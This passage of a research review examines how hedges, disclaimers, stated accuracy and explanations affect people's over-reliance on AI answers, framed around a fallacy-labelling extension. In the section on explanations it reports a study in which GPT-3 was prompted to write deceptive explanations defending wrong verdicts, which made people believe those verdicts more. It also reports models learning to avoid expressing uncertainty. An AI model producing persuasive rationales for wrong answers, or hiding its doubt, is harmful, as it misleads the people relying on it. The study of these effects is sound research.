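In the most informative experiment on hedged answers, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 crowd workers answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were wrong. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. One group saw them without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone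 could search the web, and the AI's answers included links.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched the AI's. The group without AI never saw those answers, so its figures show how often people reached the same answer on their own.

| Group | Matched right answers | Matched wrong answers | Discrimination |
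|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |

First-person hedges reduced over-reliance without making people reject more right answers, and they significantly raised overall accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect on accuracy that wasn't statistically significant. The separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis with only four questions of each kind, so those figures are rough.

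Randomly placed hedges probably improved discrimination because they prompted people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. People without AI searched for 93% of the questions and had the highest discrimination. A hedge that carries no information about errors can therefore still help if it gets people to check and checking reveals the right answer. In the earlier comparison of three interfaces, the uniform hedge left discrimination unchanged because it made readers more reluctant to accept labels without making them reread anything.

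Kim and colleagues didn't test the same hedge on every answer, though. Their participants saw hedged and unhedged answers side by side, and the contrast may have drawn attention to the hedges. After 20 flags that all say "may be an example of", readers might stop noticing the phrase. It is also milder than "I'm not sure, but", and it is impersonal, which was the less effective form.

Hedging looks less effective when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered the share of right answers that participants matched from 94.8% to 83.1%, and the share of wrong ones from 67.2% to 52.0%. Discrimination, the gap between the two shares, rose by only 3.5 points. It rose by about the same amount in the first-person group, from roughly 36 points to 41, but even on unhedged answers that group's discrimination was much higher than that of the group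 that saw no hedges. Perhaps a few first-person hedges made people more careful throughout, or perhaps that group happened to be more careful.

We can use the rates from the impersonal group to estimate the effect of different hedges when a tool is right 80% of the time. The varying hedge below, as in the opening example, appears on 15% of right labels and 60% of wrong ones.

| | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Discrimination | Accuracy |
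|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points | 82.4% |
| Uniform hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points | 76.1% |
| Varying hedge | 93.0% | 58.1% | 35.0 points | 82.8% |

The uniform hedge reduces over-reliance the most but lowers accuracy by about six points. The varying hedge prevents more than half as many mistakes on wrong labels as the uniform hedge does, and leaves accuracy about the same. These estimates assume that people respond to a hedge the same way however often it appears. People would probably pay more attention to a hedge they had learned to associate with errors, so the estimate for the varying hedge may be too low.

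### Learning what a hedge means

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trivia game in which an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. Players could rely on Marvin or choose to look the answer up later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after confident openings and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after hedged ones.

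Players also relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time. They apparently treated an answer with no stated confidence as a confident one. A label that reads only "appeal to emotion" may likewise come across as a firm judgment.

This version can't measure discrimination directly, because the players saw no answers that could be right or wrong. If they behaved the same way with a perfect hedge, one that appeared on every wrong answer and no right ones, their discrimination would be about 80 points, even though they didn't know the capitals. With the imperfect hedge from the opening example, their discrimination would be about 36 points.

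The effect on Zhou and colleagues' players was much larger than in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, where a hedge reduced agreement with the AI by 6 to 14 points. The players had only the opening words to judge by, while the medical participants read a full answer with links, which could outweigh a few words of doubt. Argument labels are more like the medical answers, since readers can see the passage and perhaps a rationale.

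In the later versions of the game, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on Marvin. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored nothing. In one version, Marvin always worded right answers confidently and hedged wrong ones. In another, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players scored lower in those rounds and afterwards, even though the wording in the later rounds again always matched whether the answer was right. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't making an effort, which may also have removed some who found the hedges confusing.

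For an argument labeller, this suggests that a few confidently wrong labels could make readers ignore an otherwise useful signal. But forum readers rarely find out whether a label was right, so they may not lose confidence in unreliable hedges. A developer would also have to tell them that this tool's hedged labels are right half the time, because they can't learn it from experience.

### Words and percentages

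In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of showing confidence. They showed each of 5,151 American adults who use AI a single chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about gardening, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, chosen regardless of whether the answer was right. The sign was a "high" or "low" label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording such as "Plant experts agree" with icons for the sources.

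On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The effect of the confidence level didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers, or between the four formats, so high confidence made answers look slightly better without helping people tell right from wrong. Since the confidence levels contained no information about correctness, they could have helped only by prompting people to check. Participants only rated the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have followed the advice.

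The response to low confidence was surprisingly weak. Answers that came with a "low" label, a figure of 30% or an explicit suggestion to double-check were rated above the midpoint of the scale on average.

This may be partly because people interpret "confidence" differently. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but believing that the system has already checked the answer would increase over-reliance.

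A score of "85%" beside the label "appeal to emotion" is even more ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean the chance that the label is right, the amount of emotional language in the sentence, or how badly the argument fails. CogBias Detector makes this confusion more likely by showing a severity rating as well as a confidence score. "85% chance that this label is correct" is longer, but it rules out the other readings.

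Warren and colleagues cite research showing that people differ widely in how much certainty they attach to phrases such as "very confident". If a tool uses "possibly" for labels that are right half the time, a reader who takes the word to mean a 20% chance of being right will dismiss all of these labels, and one who takes it to mean 70% will accept them all. Neither will reread the passage, which is what the hedge was meant to prompt.

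Readers who agree on what a hedging word means may still disagree about what is uncertain. "This may be a false cause" could mean that the passage might be sound, or that it is flawed but the flaw might be of another kind. Tools could separate the two with wording such as "probably flawed, possibly a false cause". This would suit models' errors, since they often flag a flawed passage correctly but put the flaw in the wrong category.

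Most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, although some called them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. In the experiment, people who saw percentages trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw "high" or "low" labels. Whether lower trust is a disadvantage depends on how accurate the answers are. Earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that people classified the sentiment of texts and answered questions better when they saw an AI's numerical confidence. Percentages can also express small differences between labels, but only if the model can estimate them.

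In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants attributed first-person hedges to limitations of the system more often than impersonal ones (20.7%, compared with 7.4%). They attributed impersonal hedges to conflicting information or a hard question more often than first-person ones (51.5%, compared with 41.3%). A developer could use this difference when wording argument labels. "I'm not sure this is an appeal to emotion" suits a case in which the model might have made a mistake, and "People disagree about whether this is an appeal to emotion" suits one in which trained annotators would be divided.

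First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On average, people rated their intention to use it at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants people to keep using its extension therefore has a commercial reason to choose impersonal hedges, which do less to reduce over-reliance.

### Whether models know when to hedge

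Varying the hedge from label to label requires a model that can tell which of its labels are doubtful. Language models in 2023 were poor at this. Zhou and colleagues gave nine of them, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked the models to express their certainty, 65% of answers did so, but confident wording was more common than hedging. Confident answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

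The hedges therefore contained some information, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong, so someone who checked only the hedged ones would have missed many errors. Zhou and colleagues traced the overconfidence partly to training on people's preferences between answers. Raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty, so the models learned to avoid expressing it.

Current models are much more capable and make fewer mistakes, but they won't necessarily hedge on the ones they still make. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a dataset in which a language model writes 50 versions of the same answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to declining to reply. People then annotate the wording, and the researchers use the dataset to compare models. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic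 Confidence?* (2026) examines whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence. Such a match would help but would not be enough, because a model can be internally confident and still wrong. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about the probability a model assigns to its own words. That probability measures how likely the model was to produce the text, but users want to know how likely the text is to be true.

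Developers can check a model's stated confidence against its results. A common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the labels into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (labels in group / all labels) × |share right − stated confidence|

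Suppose the tool in the opening example shows "60%" on the 24 hedged labels and "95%" on the other 76. The hedged labels are right 50% of the time and the others 89.5%, so the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels in each group, is 0.24 × 0.10 + 0.76 × 0.055, or about 0.07.

A low calibration error doesn't prove that the confidence levels are useful. A tool that shows "80%" on every label and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but readers can't use that number to choose which labels to check, so it works like a uniform hedge or a general disclaimer. To be useful, a varying hedge also has to distinguish labels that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

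The sample of checked flags used to estimate a tool's error rate on a forum can also test for this. With 200 flags, the pattern in the opening example would give 48 hedged labels and 152 unhedged ones. The margin of error would be about 14 points for the hedged group and 5 for the unhedged one, small enough to detect a 39-point gap between them. For disputed labels, the developer could compare the tool's confidence with the share of trained annotators who accept the label. "60%" would then mean that about six in ten annotators would accept the label, which the developer can test even when there is no single correct answer.

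### When the answer is "unsure"

Some systems express doubt by declining to choose. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this with 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true, and sorted its replies into three categories:

| ChatGPT's reply | True headlines | False headlines |
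|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

In one part of the experiment, 247 people saw these replies below the headlines and 241 saw only the headlines. Each participant said whether they believed each headline. Seeing an "unsure" reply raised belief in the two false headlines that received one by 9.1 percentage points, compared with seeing the headline alone. In a separate part about sharing, it raised willingness to share them by 9.8 points.

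The result comes from only two headlines. The 95% confidence interval for belief, 1.7 to 16.4 points, accounts for variation between people but not between headlines. Something particular about the two replies could have caused the increase.

The wording may be one cause. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often began with a phrase like "It is possible that", repeated the claim, and only then noted the lack of information. Readers inclined to reject the headline might take this as mild support. Another possible cause is contrast with the other replies. ChatGPT labeled 22 of the 40 headlines false, so an "unsure" reply may have made a headline seem more credible by comparison, much as unmarked headlines seem more accurate when others carry warnings.

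That inference would usually have been correct, since 13 of the 15 headlines with an "unsure" reply were true. But if participants had generally reasoned this way, their belief in those 13 true headlines should also have risen, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant increase. This makes the wording of the two replies a somewhat better explanation, though the experiment can't confirm it.

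Overall, the replies didn't improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed was 4.5 points smaller than in the control group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. These fact-checks clearly labeled every true headline as true, whereas ChatGPT did so for only three of the 20. Forcing ChatGPT to choose between "true" and "false" didn't make it more accurate, so it wouldn't have solved the problem.

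DeVerna and colleagues note that their result seems to conflict with the finding that hedges improve accuracy, but the two findings involve different kinds of reply. "I'm not sure, but it seems the answer is yes" still gives an answer, and the hedge makes people less willing to adopt it. When the reply is only "Unsure", people rely on what they already thought and on whatever the wording suggests. On the forum, readers can check a hedged label such as "possible appeal to emotion" against the sentence, whereas "Unable to tell whether this argument is sound" gives them nothing specific to look for.

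Readers may also take "possible fallacy" as a polite way of calling an argument bad. Where fallacies are rare, most sentences with this label could be sound, and those readers would then usually be wrong. The tool could instead leave doubtful sentences unmarked, but readers might assume that it had checked those sentences and found no fallacy.

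## Disclaimers and stated accuracy

A disclaimer is easier to produce than a hedge that varies from label to label, because the developer doesn't need to know which labels are doubtful. The extension on the town forum could display "AI can make mistakes. Check important labels." The developer hopes this line will make readers trust the labels less, so that they reread a sentence labeled "appeal to emotion" and reject the label if the sentence seems reasonable.

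Any of these steps can fail. Readers may never look at the line, or may stop noticing it after seeing it on many pages. Those who do read it may become warier of every label without rereading any of the passages. Others may want to check the labels, but rereading a passage won't help them much if they can't tell a false cause from a real one.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI answers that may be wrong. They separate scepticism, checking and reliance, because people can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. Losses at each step multiply. If half of readers notice the disclaimer, 40% of those check a given label, and 60% of checks on a wrong label reveal the mistake, the disclaimer leads readers to catch 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12%, of the wrong labels.

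Lowering users' trust in an AI can do harm as well as good if they don't check its output. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. A disclaimer that only lowered trust would therefore probably work like a uniform hedge.

### Tests of warning notices

The best result for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson. They gave 400 crowd workers two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know their full context. A second group saw the model's uncertain words highlighted. A third saw an argument that implied the answer without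 stating it.

The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but only the disclaimer did so without lowering the share of correct advice that people followed. The ratio of the first column to the second rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = .04). This evidence is modest because Bo and colleagues tested 36 differences of this kind across their tasks and measures, and one or two would probably reach that level by chance. Participants' final answers didn't differ significantly in accuracy between the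 groups.

The same participants also estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. On this task, the disclaimer reduced reliance on helpful and unhelpful advice more evenly. If following advice means adopting the AI's estimate almost completely, the share who followed helpful advice fell from 47% to 39%, and the share who followed unhelpful advice fell from 32% to 21%. Discrimination, the gap between these shares, barely changed, from 15 to 18 points. One possible reason is that people can recheck a logic question by rereading it, but they can't count beans hidden behind others. Argument labels are closer to the logic questions, so disclaimers may work better for them.

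Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a notice worded much like those chatbot users see every day. They gave 186 medical students three cases, each fitting two diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

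Neither diagnosis was clearly wrong, so the experiment measures how far students followed advice, not how often they over-relied on it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. Readers who already distrust fallacy detectors may react the same way.

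Two experiments on classifying images suggest different conclusions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that people warned about AI errors adopted less of the AI's bias. Afterwards, 93% of them said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. However, people who expect errors may be more willing to report them, and the two groups' estimates of the AI's error rate didn't differ significantly (24.4% and 20.5%).

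Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a more forceful message. They told some participants to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice, then lowered the quality of the advice partway through. According to TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, this instruction didn't improve performance and tended to make it worse.

### Short lessons about AI

If a one-line disclaimer is too little, a developer might offer a short lesson on how language models work and where they fail. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such a lesson on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Half read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The others spent about four minutes reading the same introduction plus sections on how the model works, its limitations and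 how to use it wisely. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong.

| Text | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

The drop in over-reliance wasn't statistically significant, while the drop in following right answers was. On these figures, the lesson made students more suspicious and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a useful effect is still possible, because there were so few students that a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase.

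Other measurements help to show where the lesson failed. Students who read the full lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. They also took no longer to decide whether to use its answers, so they probably didn't check them more carefully. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, whereas people can skip a browser extension's instructions and still use it.

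Other lessons have done better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports that one improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments. In one, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In the other, a short warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance.

Even long training doesn't eliminate automation bias. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who could consult error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the course helped.

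The same lesson may also help some people and harm others. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial improved reliance among people who had overestimated their performance but worsened it among those who had underestimated theirs. The tutorial made no significant difference to behaviour overall, so an average effect near zero can hide changes in both directions.

### Repetition and placement

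None of these experiments shows what happens after weeks of seeing the same notice. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study saw the disclaimer only four times. The researchers warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore frequent warnings, and suggest varying the disclaimer or showing it only where errors are especially common. A developer could measure this fatigue by planting wrong labels in the first and sixth weeks of use and comparing how often readers with and without the disclaimer follow them.

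The evidence on placement is thin too. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them as follows:

| Disclaimer | Average influence |
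|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences weren't statistically significant. The measure may also be unreliable, since in the first row people reported moderate influence from a disclaimer they hadn't seen. Todkar interprets the low rating for banners on the AI texts as a sign that people had learned to ignore the banners, but the study didn't track attention or compare early exposures with later ones.

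Placing a disclaimer for argument labels involves a trade-off. Readers can easily miss a notice at the foot of the page, and may not have reached it when they look at a highlight halfway up. A notice beside every label appears when the reader needs it, but a page with 20 labels repeats the same sentence 20 times. The notice is then effectively a uniform hedge, and readers may start ignoring it sooner.

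### What "84% accurate" tells a reader

Some tools state their accuracy as well as giving a general warning. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* cites a design guideline that developers should make clear how well a system performs. The description that users saw on opening the *Iffy-Or-Not* extension gave its accuracy as 84% and warned that language models can make mistakes.

Of the 18 participants, 13 responded with scepticism, four were unconcerned and one trusted the extension more. The figure probably did not cause the scepticism. Some of the 13 described themselves as naturally cynical or said they already knew that AI couldn't be fully accurate, and others wanted to use the extension before judging it. After trying it, one participant guessed that it was right "maybe 70-80% generally".

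These attitudes don't show how much participants relied on the highlights. A participant who says that no AI is perfect might still accept all four highlights in a post. Everyone also saw the same accuracy figure, so the study can't show whether stating it changed how people used the highlights. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same labels, telling only one group that the tool is 84% accurate, and comparing how well each group distinguishes correct labels from incorrect ones.

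A single figure for the whole tool can't show which labels are wrong, but it can help readers decide how sure they need to be before overruling one. Let p be the share of labels that are right, and q the chance that the reader's own judgment of the passage is right. If the reader disagrees with the label, and the two make mistakes independently, the chance that the label is right is:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

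Suppose 84% of labels are right. If a reader thinks a labelled sentence is sound, but only on a hunch that would be right 60% of the time, the label still has a 78% chance of being right. If the reader has noticed something that makes their judgment 95% reliable, that chance falls to 22%. In general, readers should overrule a label when their own judgment is more reliable than the labels are. The stated accuracy therefore supports giving up weak hunches and keeping strong objections, but readers have to tell the two apart themselves.

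Benchmark accuracy can also be a poor estimate of p on a real forum. If only 35% of the flags there are right, the reader with the 60% hunch should overrule the label, which has a 26% chance of being right. A reader who believed the 84% figure would wrongly accept it.

An error rate for each type of label would be more useful. In the *Iffy-Or-Not* developers' test, the model misclassified 9% of personal attacks but 24% of appeals to emotion. These figures measure how often the model mislabelled passages of each type, but a reader who sees a label needs to know how often that label is wrong. A developer could estimate this by checking a sample of flagged passages, then show the result beside each type of label.

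A notice could also tell readers what to look for in the passage by describing a typical mistake, such as "This tool often marks a sentence as a personal attack just because it contains an insult." Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, but they considered more targeted information promising. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task.

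### The case for keeping a disclaimer

Disclaimers are easy to add and quick to read. They work with any model, including one that can't estimate its own confidence. They may also inform new users of a fallacy detector, who may not know that language models can make convincing mistakes. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new users and in tools used only occasionally. The medical students' scepticism is consistent with this, because a warning has little effect on people who already believe it.

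All three changes in Bo and colleagues' experiment, including the disclaimer, made the advice seem slightly less helpful. A disclaimer can also reassure people. One of Todkar's participants said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. A single comment doesn't show that this is common, but it is a reason to test a disclaimer before relying on it.

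Disclaimers also help to assign responsibility by telling readers that the final judgment is theirs. This seems fair when readers can check the label against the text, but it may not protect the developer. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations verify AI output, not only on whether they disclosed that it could be wrong. A wrong argument label may also harm someone who never installed the extension, agreed to its terms or saw the disclaimer, such as the resident whose reasonable post is labelled "appeal to emotion".

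### Awareness of automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

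A browser extension for forum readers would probably not count as high-risk. But the listed uses include evaluating students' learning, so software that labels fallacies in essays to help teachers grade them could fall under Article 14 from December 2027.

The evidence only weakly supports awareness as a remedy on its own. A disclaimer improved people's reliance on AI for logic questions but not for estimates, and the Estonian students became more suspicious without becoming more discerning. Most of these warnings were also about the software's mistakes, whereas Article 14 concerns people's own tendency to defer. A teacher may know the software makes mistakes and still assume they would notice one.

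Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. A teacher who sees the label "appeal to emotion" on a student's essay would need to be able to see why the software chose it and have enough time to reread the paragraph.

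## Showing the reasons behind a label

A rationale for the label "appeal to emotion" can point to particular words in a student's essay and the rule they break, so the teacher can check both against the paragraph. But a rationale is also an argument for the label. A language model can write a fluent rationale for a wrong label as easily as for a right one, and a teacher with no firm view of the paragraph may find it convincing.

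Showing the reasons behind a label can help readers check it, but it can also persuade them to accept it. Both effects should lead readers to follow correct labels more often. When a label is wrong, checking helps readers notice the mistake, while persuasion makes them more likely to miss it. Researchers have mostly studied this conflict with explanations of factual answers and of verdicts on news, and rarely with labels on arguments.

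### When a reason is worth checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed a cost-benefit account of why explanations reduce over-reliance in some experiments but not others. According to He, Naphade and Huang in *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), the account holds that explanations fail when they don't reduce the mental effort of verifying the AI's answer, or when that effort outweighs the expected benefit. A rationale should therefore help mainly when it makes checking the answer take less effort than working the problem out alone.

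One can write the idea as a simple rule. A reader checks a label when:

w × d × V > c

Here w is the reader's estimate of the chance that the label is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, V is the effort the reader would spend to avoid following a wrong label, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a reader thinks that 20% of labels are wrong (w = 0.2) and would spend 100 seconds to avoid following a wrong one (V = 100).

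| | Time to check | Chance of spotting a mistake | Expected gain | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 30 seconds | 60% | 12 seconds | No |
| Short rationale quoting the disputed words | 8 seconds | 80% | 16 seconds | Yes |
| Long rationale | 40 seconds | 60% | 12 seconds | No |

The result also depends on the stakes. A teacher who is about to lower a grade might be willing to spend 300 seconds to avoid a mistake. The expected gain without a rationale is then 36 seconds, so rereading the paragraph is worthwhile with or without a rationale.

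A persuasive rationale can lower w, the reader's estimate of the chance that the label is wrong. If the short rationale lowers it to 5%, the expected gain from checking falls to 0.05 × 0.8 × 100, or 4 seconds. Even an 8-second check no longer seems worthwhile, although the label is no more likely to be right than before.

He and colleagues expected explanations to be of little use for labelling short texts, because choosing a label oneself usually takes less effort than also reading and assessing an explanation. Many forum sentences are short, and a 60-word rationale for the label on "Think of the parents who will get that phone call" takes longer to read than the sentence itself. A rationale can save more effort when readers must compare the sentence with something elsewhere, such as an opponent's post several screens up.

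### Explanations for right and wrong verdicts

*Wearable Reasoner* (Danry et al., 2020), an early test of something close to argument labels, presented a wearable device that analysed spoken claims and told the wearer whether each came with supporting evidence. According to a Hackster.io article, *Trust Me, I'm an AI*, the device had two modes. In one, the wearer heard only whether a claim was supported, and in the other, the wearer also heard a sample of any evidence. The device's classifier had an average accuracy of 90.5%.

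When the feedback included explanations, people rated claims that came with evidence as significantly more reasonable than claims without it, and agreed with them more. The developers hoped for this, but hearing the evidence again may have made those claims more convincing regardless of what people thought of the label. These ratings of the claims also don't show whether the explanations helped people notice wrong labels.

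A later experiment from the same laboratory included many wrong verdicts. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines (11,780 observations) from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After rating a headline, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that 289 participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the other 300 also saw an explanation.

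The researchers called an explanation "deceptive" if it defended the wrong verdict, and about half did. To produce these, they had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is FALSE because" for true headlines and "This is TRUE because" for false ones. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour, named its campaign, and mentioned a stop in Raleigh. These details sound well informed, but they describe a different event from the one in the headline.

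The table gives the estimated effects of wrong verdicts on belief, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines called true | True headlines called false |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

In both cases, explanations increased the effect of a wrong verdict by a little over 40%. Explanations for a fallacy detector's mistakes would probably have a smaller effect. Danry and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked explanations, to test deceptive explanations at their most persuasive. Their participants could also check an explanation only against the headline and their own knowledge, whereas a forum reader can look at the argument itself. On the other hand, GPT-3 was a much weaker writer than current models.

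Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, and suggest that novelty or emotional content made them more persuasive. A simpler reason may be that participants' first ratings already leaned towards the truth, which would leave deceptive explanations more room to change them even if both kinds were equally persuasive. For example, someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

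People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected by wrong verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with explanations. People who trusted AI more gave more weight to wrong verdicts, but adding an explanation didn't significantly widen that gap. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it somewhat more when a deceptive explanation supported it.

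### Reasons that don't support the verdict

Danry and colleagues also examined whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be true. When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, participants believed the headline significantly less (by 0.35 points) if the explanation was invalid. They may have noticed that the reasons had little to do with the verdict. The researchers conclude that learning to spot bad reasoning could help people resist deceptive explanations.

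This protection may not extend to wrong argument labels. When an explanation argued that a true headline was false, its validity made no significant difference. A wrong fallacy label is closer to this case, because it also criticises something sound. People may accept almost any reason for doubting a claim, while demanding a proper argument before they believe a doubtful one. If so, even a poor rationale could make a wrong "false cause" label convincing. The Greek teachers deferred more to an algorithm's harsh grades, which also suggests this, although those grades came without reasons.

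Rationales for argument labels also raise a difficulty that fact-checks don't, because readers need the same skill to notice that a rationale doesn't support its label as they need to find the fallacy themselves. Someone who can't tell a false cause from a real one often can't judge an explanation of the difference.

### Explanations and sources

Bansal and colleagues raised the worry that explanations increase over-reliance in 2021, after the experiment with law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. In a small fact-checking study from 2024, with 16 people per group, Si and colleagues found that explanations from language models led people to follow wrong answers more often.

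Some of the researchers behind the hedging experiment on medical questions have since tested this on a larger scale. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

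| Added to the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
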